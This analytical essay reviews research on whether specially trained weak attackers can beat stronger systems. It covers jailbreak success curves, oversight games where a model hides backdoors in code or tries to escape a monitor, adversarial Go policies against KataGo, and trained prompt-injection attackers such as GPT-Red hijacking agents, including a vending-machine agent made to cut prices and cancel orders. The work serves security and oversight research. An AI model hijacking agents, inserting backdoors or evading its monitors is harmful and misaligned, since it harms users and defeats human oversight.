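The curve gives a way to put a number on what training adds. Take an invented attacker that scores 0.44 on MMLU-Pro, between the unlocked versions of Llama 3.1 8B (0.40) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.46), and a target that scores 0.85. The logits of these scores are −0.24 and 1.73, so the gap is −1.98. The stated median curve then gives

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=1.73\times(-1.98)-0.79\approx-4.21$$

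which is a success rate of about 1.5%.

Suppose that someone trains this attacker on the task without changing its MMLU-Pro score, and it then succeeds half the time. The specialisation gain is 48.5 percentage points. We can also express this gain as the general capability an untrained attacker would need for the same result. A success rate of 50% has a logit of zero, so the gap would have to be 0.79/1.73, or 0.46, in the attacker's favour, which corresponds to an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.90. On this curve, narrow training would have raised attack success as much as increasing the model's general score from 0.44 to 0.90, slightly above the score that Panfilov and colleagues assign to a human.

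The result depends heavily on which curve makes the prediction.

| Curve | Predicted success at 0.44 | Gain if trained to 50% | Untrained score needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated median ($k=1.73$, $b=-0.79$) | 1.5% | 48.5 points | 0.90 |
| Medians of the listed fits ($k=1.45$, $b=1.23$) | 16% | 34 points | 0.71 |
| Fit for o3 alone ($k=1.01$, $b=0.73$) | 22% | 28 points | 0.73 |

The same trained attacker looks exceptional on the first curve but only good on the others. The average 95% interval around predictions for a single target is up to 46 points wide, so a gain of 28 points isn't far outside the normal variation. The gain from training is hard to measure unless a study also runs untrained attackers against the same target.

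On every curve, though, the trained attacker would beat the best untrained one in the study. That untrained attacker scored 0.62 and would succeed 5% of the time on the stated curve and 36–37% on the other two. An untrained attacker would need a score of at least 0.71 to reach 50%. No attacker in the sample scored that high, so the last column of the table is an extrapolation. The column also doesn't show whether such training is possible. *Language models trained to attack stronger models* are the obvious place to look for an answer.

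### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues ask a similar question about oversight. They have language models play games against each other in which the supervised system, called Houdini, tries to get past its overseer, called the Guard. They rate each model in both roles and compare the two ratings with its Chatbot Arena rating, a proxy for general capability.

Written out, with $g$ for the general rating, their curve for skill at a game is

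$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Between the two flat parts, each additional point of general rating is worth $\alpha$ points in the game.

Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a counting game in which players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last one wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings showed all three parts of the curve, with some deviations among weaker models. The top is flat because the game has a perfect strategy, which is to leave the opponent a multiple of five whenever possible. A program of a few lines can follow that rule, so it belongs on the top plateau despite having no general capability. The curve can therefore describe a range of general models accurately and still completely fail to predict a specialist's rating.

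The four main games have more to do with oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a working program, which must still pass its normal tests, and the Guard looks for tampering. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

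| Game | Houdini's rating as general capability rises | Guard's rating | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Stays flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

General capability helps, but how much depends on the game and the role. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable overseer does better, but a more capable adversary gains almost nothing. The Debate result comes from questions about common misconceptions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither side improved much with greater capability.

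In Backdoor Code, the advantage goes to the attacker. More capable models produced more hidden faults that worked, but the Guard was no less likely to catch working faults from more capable models. Much of the rise in Houdini's rating in this game therefore reflects better programming rather than better deception. Treating the slope as a measure of deceptive skill would lead to the wrong conclusion about what further training might improve.

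The success rates in the table describe *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. More steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. When a point of general rating is worth one point in the game for both roles, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

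Here $\Delta_g$ is the gap in general capability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and $\Delta_d$ is the gap between their ratings in the game. When $\Delta_g$ is 500 and $\Delta_d$ is 300, a single check succeeds 15% of the time, two steps succeed 18% of the time and three succeed 16%. Nesting helps much more when the game favours the overseer. If the final Houdini is 1,000 points ahead in general capability but no better at the game, one check succeeds half the time and five steps succeed 95% of the time.

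Engels and colleagues calculated estimates for the four games from their fitted slopes, using the best number of steps. The estimates are low, and the one for Debate is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. The models in the experiments scored from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a range of only 274 points. To estimate results for a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond the data and assumed that the lines don't level off.

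The formula shows how much a specialist overseer could help. In the example with the 300-point game gap, suppose that training raises the first Guard's rating in the game by 200 points without changing its general rating. A single check would then succeed 36% of the time instead of 15%, a much larger improvement than adding a second step gives. Engels and colleagues see the flat line for debaters as a hint that an agent specialised in oversight could remain effective against extremely persuasive opponents, but they didn't train such an agent.

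### Why trained attackers and overseers lie outside both samples

Both studies used general-purpose models that followed instructions, so testing more such models would make the curves more precise but wouldn't show where a model trained specifically on the task would fall. To find out, someone would have to train a weak model on the task, check that its general capability score hasn't changed, and test it against the same opponents as the models without that training.

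Panfilov and colleagues concede that such training could break their framework, but reply that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. This limits how long a trained attacker stays useful.

This answer is weaker for a particular deployed model. Panfilov and colleagues fit a separate curve to each target, and a company that relies on a capability margin wants to know how often weak attackers will succeed against the model it is running now. An attacker that breaks only that model makes the prediction wrong. When the company replaces the model, it may be possible to retrain the attacker, as Wang and colleagues did against the updated KataGo.

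Poor transfer also matters less for an overseer. A company that trains a small monitor usually knows which model it will watch and decides when that model changes, so it can retrain the two together. The monitor still has to detect attacks it wasn't trained on, and neither study tests that.

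## Training a weak player to beat a superhuman one

The most thorough experiments on what narrow training adds come from Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called the group's liberties.

### Learning only from games against KataGo

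KataGo has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. It learned by playing millions of games against itself (self-play). Wang and colleagues kept most of this training method but had the adversary play a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. They trained the adversary only on its own moves from those games, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

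Wang and colleagues also changed the search. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way KataGo does, which is true in self-play. The adversary's search instead takes the opponent's replies from a copy of KataGo's network. The attacker must therefore be able to run that network on any position, but doesn't need to see its weights. Simulating KataGo's search as well would have taken far more computation, so they mostly treated KataGo as a player that doesn't look ahead. This worked even when the real KataGo did look ahead.

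The adversary's network started from random weights and was small, needing about a forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. In the longer of their two training runs, they then increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 positions per move. KataGo's training method also helped, because it has the network predict details such as who will end up owning each point, and a player can learn from those even in a lost game.

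The finished adversary still uses the copy of KataGo's network to search for moves during play, so it isn't entirely a weak player working alone. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues later trained an adversary of the same kind that won 81% of its games with this search and 13% without it.

### Getting KataGo to stop too early

The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. Play stops when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones could not avoid capture and remove them, but the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used mostly omit that step. Under those rules, an area that still contains enemy stones may count for neither player, even if those stones could never have survived. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed instead of capturing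 them, the adversary passed too, and only the corner counted in full.

KataGo had trained on these scoring rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional features that make it pass in a more human way, so the result is more than a disagreement over rules. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. Its network was also badly wrong about the score. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its lead at 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

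The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days on V100 chips, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% if the adversary used a simulation of KataGo's search that needed more computation. By 32 positions, it could not win. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board also won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues fixed the weakness simply by stopping KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost every game after that.

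The passing exploit therefore took little compute to find but is weak evidence about superhuman play. Better evidence comes from the new adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the patched KataGo.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The second adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as a human amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the ring, which is large enough to decide the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

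| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but slowly. Going from 4,096 to 10 million positions would add roughly 1,700 Elo points to KataGo's strength if it kept improving at the rate Wang and colleagues use in their own estimates, but the adversary's lead shrank by only about 460 points. One reason is that the adversary had trained against heavy search and had learned to set traps that take more look-ahead to spot. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion positions of search on five board positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all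 five.

Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation, which lowers the share to about 10%. Most of the improvement came well before the end of training. On the original estimate, after using 4.7% of KataGo's computation, the adversary won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, and after 7.6% it won 94%.

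The new adversary was still a poor Go player. It lost to the novice on Wang's team by 36.5 and 65.5 points, though it did better than the passing adversary. These games were slightly unfair to it because its search predicted KataGo's moves even though it was playing a human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since their adversaries also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. For example, by the end of its training, the passing adversary won only about 22% of its games against the weaker version it had first learned to beat.

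### From KataGo to other programs

Without further training, the ring adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low for an attacker, but a beginner should never beat either program. The adversary was still simulating KataGo in these games, so its search kept predicting the wrong replies.

The strategy worked much better against other programs when a person played it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine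 beat KataGo and Leela Zero as well, with each examining 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

Strong players do far worse against KataGo with ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin started the deciding game with a two-stone advantage, and people in the Go world had expected one win at most. Pelrine, who is far from the top of that ranking, gave an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone advantage and won.

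Finding the weakness took thousands of GPU-days of training, but afterwards a person could exploit it after some study. Someone who assesses a system only by the general skill of its likely attackers would miss this, because Pelrine's general skill at Go had hardly changed.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation on the forum LessWrong in 2023. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by relaying running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a large ring a total can travel all the way round and be added to itself. The network then counts the same liberties two or three times and rates the ring as much safer than it is.

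Wu supported this with edited positions. Breaking the ring while leaving the rest of the fight unchanged, including the surrounded group inside, removes the misjudgement. A correct method of counting would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and self-play provided little training pressure towards it because, Wu estimates, large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Wu was more than 70% confident that the network type combined with scarce data was the main reason for the misjudgement. As further support, KataGo's judgement of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its training games started from them.

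Large rings almost never appeared in the games that determined KataGo's rating, so the rating is almost no evidence of how well it handles them. This scarcity matters for capability margins in general, because a much stronger player with the same gap in its experience would have had the same weakness despite its higher rating.

### Three attempts to repair it

Tseng and colleagues asked whether a determined defender could fix the weakness. Go seemed to favour the defender, because the programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and beginners can learn to defend against the ring in a few minutes. The team tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could have stopped any of the attacks, often with a single obvious capture.

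| Defended KataGo | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
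| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

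**Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's official training added ring positions in December 2022. This soon stopped the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further until it could beat KataGo again. They also found an unrelated weakness, the gift attack, by restarting training from an early version of the adversary that had not yet discovered the ring. In this attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had as good as captured survives.

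Wu's explanation of the gift attack, in a comment on the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, is similar to the one for rings. The exact form of the repetition rule affects the right move in almost no positions, and KataGo's predictions in the gift attack positions didn't change when Wu changed the rule. The network had apparently never learned that the rule could matter there. Because the mistake is only two or three moves deep, search corrects it more easily than it corrects the mistake about rings.

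Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary, a far larger share than in its official training. Each new KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time, given enough search. But the ninth adversary still won 59% of its games against the final KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. All the adversaries used rings, with differences in size, place and inner shape that a human would find minor. The training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it started from.

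If convolution caused the problem, a vision transformer might avoid it, because it can relate distant points on the board directly. The team trained a transformer-based Go program that won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it plays at top human level with enough search. The original ring adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games when the program used light search. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78%, even when the program used heavy search.

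This result counts against the architectural half of Wu's explanation, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope. The half about scarce data still stands, and Wu's later comment relies on it. Fights involving rings vary too much for a few examples to cover them, and what KataGo has learned about ordinary fights doesn't carry over. Each adversary then finds one or two of the remaining gaps and doesn't search for more.

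### Whether attacks became more expensive

*Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks needed more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The nine-round defence is the clearest case. One new adversary, which took 1,401 GPU-days in total, won 81% of its games when the defended KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Against the original patched KataGo, about 750 GPU-days had been enough to win 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move. The ninth adversary in the series did much better, but it and its predecessors had together used 7,337 GPU-days, over three times as many as the first ring adversary.

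Adapting an existing adversary can take much less computation than the shares in the table suggest, because those shares include all the computation used for earlier adversaries. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo was adapted from one that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days. The adaptation took another 293, or 0.7% of the computation used to train the KataGo network. So the defences increased the computation needed to find an attack that works against heavy search, but an update to KataGo did little to protect it from a team that had kept its previous adversary.

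People also found the newer attacks harder to copy. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine could carry out the gift attack only when KataGo did no real search, and his attempts failed when it searched 256 or 512 positions per move. One of the newer ring attacks failed more than 20 times before the first win, but with another, which uses a bigger ring, Pelrine won on the third attempt against the December 2023 network searching 4,096 positions per move.

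No one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. Shin's match did test a recent KataGo, but in the deciding game he avoided complicated fighting and won by holding territory, which gives no sign of an exploit. It is therefore an open question whether today's networks still misjudge rings, though every defended network that Tseng and colleagues attacked did.

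### Exploiters in other games

The Go experiments grew out of earlier work on simulated robots. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against humanoid figures that had learned to compete through self-play. Those figures were worse than humans at their tasks, so they may have been easy to beat simply because they weren't very good. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo to test that possibility, and KataGo's losses rule out low skill as a general explanation.

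Timbers and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the program from which KataGo's training method descends. Wang and colleagues report that this exploiter won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move. Using several chains of comparisons, they estimate that AlphaZero's strength at the 800-position setting was anywhere from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman. The result is still useful evidence, because a second team found a weakness in a separately trained program.

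The gain was much smaller in liar's poker. Elite human players with no special training against Solly won 52% of 100 hands, while the exploiter that Dewey and colleagues trained won 56%. The humans played too few hands for this difference to be statistically significant. Solly may have been harder to exploit because its training method aims at an equilibrium, a strategy no opponent can exploit, whereas plain self-play only trains a player to beat its current self. But the game was also far smaller than Go, so any kind of self-play would have left fewer situations unexplored, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

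Video games look more like Go. Strong results against ordinary opponents did little to protect the Pokémon agents of *VGC-Bench* or the fighting-game agents of *FootsiesGym* from being exploited. *FightLadder* (2024) describes another fighting game, in which researchers trained an agent that consistently beat all 12 built-in characters. They still found it difficult to train an unexploitable agent for two-player matches, at least without human knowledge or demonstrations. None of these agents was superhuman by anything like KataGo's margin, so the results show that the pattern is common among game-playing programs but not how often it persists among the strongest ones.

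### Frozen opponents, large budgets and fragile programs

One objection is that few attackers will have a frozen opponent that they can play about a million times. Tseng and colleagues propose denying attackers this advantage by using defenders that keep updating while an attacker is still learning.

This objection is strong if the target's weaknesses are unique to it, but weaker if an attacker can download another system that shares them. Pelrine learned the ring strategy from games against KataGo and then beat Leela Zero, while others beat FineArt, whose code isn't public. None of these players needed to query the target's network or play it a million times. Limiting access would have stopped the training run, but not the people who learned the strategy from it.

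The budget is a fair objection too, since 2,223 GPU-days is beyond a hobbyist. It equals about 700 days on a single A100, a newer chip, or a week on 100 of them, by Wang and colleagues' conversion rates. Much of that compute went on running KataGo rather than on training the adversary, which played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. The late games took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so heavily in them. The compute an attacker needs therefore depends a good deal on how much the target uses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes searching for weaknesses by training an adversary as expensive and presents a faster method that needs no training. That method finds situations in which a program fails, but an attacker would still need a way to bring them about.

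Even with that budget, specialisation made a large difference. The fair comparison is with a general Go program given the same resources, which is roughly KataGo after 14% of its training. The finished KataGo would presumably beat that program in most games, whereas the adversary used the same share of computation to win 97% of its games. The vision transformer is the exception among the defended programs. Its attacker used more than four times as much computation as the target in total, and the additional training alone took about 73% as much, so this result is weak evidence about whether an attack can succeed with little computation.

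It is harder to judge whether Go programs are unusually fragile. Wang and colleagues accept that they may be, since the leading programs share a training method and turned out to share a blind spot. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been easier to defend than most domains, and their defences still failed. Results in other games range from almost certain defeat to a few percentage points, and the difference doesn't track how highly the targets were rated. It seems to depend more on what the target's training left out, which a rating earned in ordinary play doesn't measure.

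## Language models trained to attack stronger models

Most language models worth attacking run on a company's servers. An outsider can send text and read the replies but can't copy or inspect the network, and every query costs money. Since 2025, several teams have trained language models to attack others under these conditions, with much less access than Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. Most of these teams chose prompt injection against agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser on someone's behalf.

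### Small attackers and large targets

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to attack other models, training a separate attacker for each main target. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough to run on a single graphics card. On 100 test cases, the attackers hijacked GPT-4o in 98% and GPT-5 in 72%. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 0% against both. Hand-written attacks succeeded in at most 3% of cases against GPT-4o and in none against GPT-5.

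The test favours the attacker, because the target has only two tools and the attacker wants it to use one of them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with many more tools, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 51% of the time. GPT-4o carried out only 63% of those actions when the user asked for them directly, so 51% is closer to the maximum than it looks. Training also required a lot of access to the target. With the settings Wen and colleagues list, each attacker makes about 99,000 attempts, and they warn that a provider might notice so many hostile queries and ban the account.

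*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) used an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and allowed it up to 260 queries to the target in each test case. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model succeeded in 58% of AgentDojo's 949 cases, compared with 23.6% for the best of six fixed templates. Against GPT-5 nano, it succeeded in only 11.5%, compared with 1.6% for the best template.

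A template gets one try at each case, so some of the trained attacker's lead comes from making repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues separated this effect from that of training by letting the untrained model make repeated attempts on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Against GPT-4.1 nano, the untrained model succeeded in 88% of cases, and training raised that to 98%. Against GPT-5 nano, which is harder to hijack, training raised success from 19% to 37%. Repeated attempts therefore account for most of the success against GPT-4.1 nano and about half of it against GPT-5 nano.

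Wen and colleagues also tested their untrained model, but it was a weak baseline even against an easy target. Against another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, instructions rewritten by the untrained attacker worked in 25% of cases, compared with 31% for the original instructions. The untrained attacker may have scored 0% against GPT-4o because it hadn't learned what kind of text was needed, rather than because a model of its size couldn't produce it.

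### Why these rates don't belong on the capability-gap curve

Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the attackers that Panfilov and colleagues used to fit their curve. But subtracting the curve's prediction for that model from 98% would give a very poor measure of the gain from specialisation.

The curve describes jailbreaks, where the attacker wants the target to answer a harmful request. A prompt injection has to make the target use a particular tool with the right details, and Chen and colleagues argue that making a model more compliant in general doesn't achieve this. The targets also differ, since Panfilov and colleagues tested neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5.

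The success rates are also hard to compare because the studies allowed different numbers of attempts. Panfilov and colleagues counted the best of up to 25 attempts, and Chen and colleagues allowed 260 queries. No formula reliably converts a rate for one number of attempts into a rate for another, as results from a third small attacker show. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained attacker with four billion parameters that hijacked GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, in 18.3% of single attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance in every case, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 87% of cases. The measured figure was 45.0%, because the attacker succeeded easily in some cases and almost never in others.

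Wen and colleagues also trained jailbreaking attackers, and those results are closer to what the curve describes, although the requests and the automatic judge differ from those used for the curve. Their attackers succeeded on 99% of harmful requests against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreak-R1, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, reached only 47% against GPT-4o and 3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same requests, with ten attempts each. Even among attackers trained for the same task, then, success depends heavily on how they were trained.

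### The same model before and after attack training

A cleaner measurement would test one model with and without attack training, against the same target and with the same access. OpenAI came close to this in 2026 with GPT-Red, an attacker described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to attack a varied group of other models. The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and the paper calls it the largest documented safety training run.

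Wallace and colleagues also mixed in some of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep its other abilities. GPT-Red should therefore have about the same general capability as GPT-5.5, although they don't give general benchmark scores for it. Any difference in how well the two models attack should come mostly from the attack training.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red could test drafts on the target before submitting one. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that access and much better with it, but GPT-Red still succeeded in far more scenarios.

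Access therefore explains part of the 71-point lead over humans, and attack training explains only the rest. GPT-Red tended to query the target more often than GPT-5.5 did, but it also succeeded more often after the same number of queries, so persistence doesn't fully explain the effect of attack training. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

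In the second comparison, both models had to make a coding agent, built on GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten different tasks. They could work through the tasks in any order and apply lessons from one to the next. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones and used fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The experiment was small, with only three runs per model, and OpenAI was testing its own unreleased system. But it shows that the measured gain from specialisation depends on how hard the tasks are, since a test made up only of the easy ones would have put the gain near zero.

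Chen and colleagues found the same pattern at a much smaller scale. They compared their trained attacker with an evolutionary search, which used the same small model, without training it, to vary the best attacks found so far. Against one target with four billion parameters, the trained attacker succeeded in 42.5% of cases and the search in 40%. Against another target of the same size, both succeeded in 35%. Against GPT-5 nano on the banking tasks, the trained attacker succeeded in 36.6% of cases and the search in 13.9%.

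A strong generalist with the same access would probably do as well as a specialist against easy targets and worse against hard ones. For small specialists, this is an extrapolation, because neither Wen and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a leading general-purpose model as the attacker with the same number of queries. GPT-5.5 might well beat an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters against most targets.

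GPT-Red also leaves the central question about capability margins partly open, because its general capability was at least that of the models it attacked in these comparisons. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the claim that weak attackers fail against strong targets. The small attackers' success does contradict it, at least for the targets they trained on, but it is harder to isolate how much of that success comes from training. The two kinds of study make a better case together than either does alone. One shows that attack training substantially improves even a frontier model's attacks, and the other shows that models far smaller than their targets can reach high success rates with it.

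GPT-Red also succeeded against a system in ordinary use, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI doesn't report whether GPT-5.5 could have done the same.

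### Whether the skill carries over to other targets

Panfilov and colleagues replied that trained attackers transfer poorly. Wen and colleagues' test of this claim is unusually complete because they ran each attacker against targets it hadn't trained on. The figures are percentages of the 100 test cases.

| Attacker trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
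|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 1 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 63 | 72 | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 92 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 0 | 8 | 83 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 77 |

On average, these attackers succeeded in 84% of cases against the model they were trained to attack and 19% against the others, while the untrained model averaged under 1%. Most of the gain from training was therefore lost when the target changed. None of it carried over to GPT-5, which no attacker hijacked more than 1% of the time without training on it.

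The target's general capability doesn't explain the pattern well. The attacker trained against GPT-4o never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hijacked its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, in 38% of cases. Each target seems to have some weaknesses of its own and some it shares with others. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) similarly reports that an attacker trained against a Qwen2.5 model succeeded 57.8% of the time against the much larger DeepSeek V3.1 but largely failed against model families designed with more attention to security.

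How well an attack transfers depends on the task as well as the target model. Chen and colleagues took attack texts developed against GPT-5 nano and reused them on other models. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the texts worked in 1.7% of attempts when the attacker's goal stayed fixed across 16 banking tasks, and in 55.8% on eight pairs of tasks and goals from across AgentDojo. Eight pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any single transfer figure.

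*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes attackers that jailbreak a target over several turns of conversation, and reports that they transfer better to other models when trained against stronger targets. An attacker trained against two model families had an average success rate of 86% on those two and 90% on Qwen, a family it hadn't seen. Transfer still depended partly on the target. An attacker trained against OpenAI's open-weight model worked well on Qwen but less well on Llama.

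Wallace and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained only the attacker. It became good mainly against the defender it had practised on, did worse against others, and was more likely to settle on one style of attack. They mention this result without giving the data. GPT-Red's defenders trained at the same time as GPT-Red, so an attack that had worked soon stopped working. Training with a single defender often produced the same narrowness even when the defender was learning too, so they used many.

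When both sides trained, later versions of GPT-Red did better against nearly every version of the defender, including the early ones. By the end of its training, the Go adversary usually lost to a weak version of KataGo that it had once beaten. GPT-Red seems to have become better at the task as a whole, whereas the Go adversary found a best response to one player.

An attack that breaks one model may be useless against another, even when the attacker that produced it can break both. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Those attacks didn't always work, but the attacker could succeed against all nine defenders because it examined each one and adapted. An attacker's ability to find attacks carries over to a new target if it can query that target.

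Results from the small attacker that Yin and colleagues trained support the same conclusion. Its last training target was GPT-5.6 Terra, and it then succeeded against six other recent models without further training. One was the newer GPT-6 Luna, which it hijacked in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. Against Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, its success rate rose from 35.5% to 82.3% after some additional training. The attacker also worked on all four parts of AgentDojo, although it had been trained on a different benchmark.

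The argument that trained attackers transfer poorly to new targets holds for most of the attackers that Wen and colleagues trained, each of which focused on one main commercial target. It is much weaker for attackers that practised on several strong targets. Even when an attacker transfers only partly, training it further is likely to take less effort than starting again.

### Retraining the target

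OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its own models harder to attack. It had used weaker precursors to train earlier GPT-5 models, and it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. Wallace and colleagues then repeated the contest scenarios with GPT-5.6 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though it could still test drafts on the target and the additional safeguards of a deployed system were absent. None of the human-written attacks from the original contest worked against GPT-5.6.

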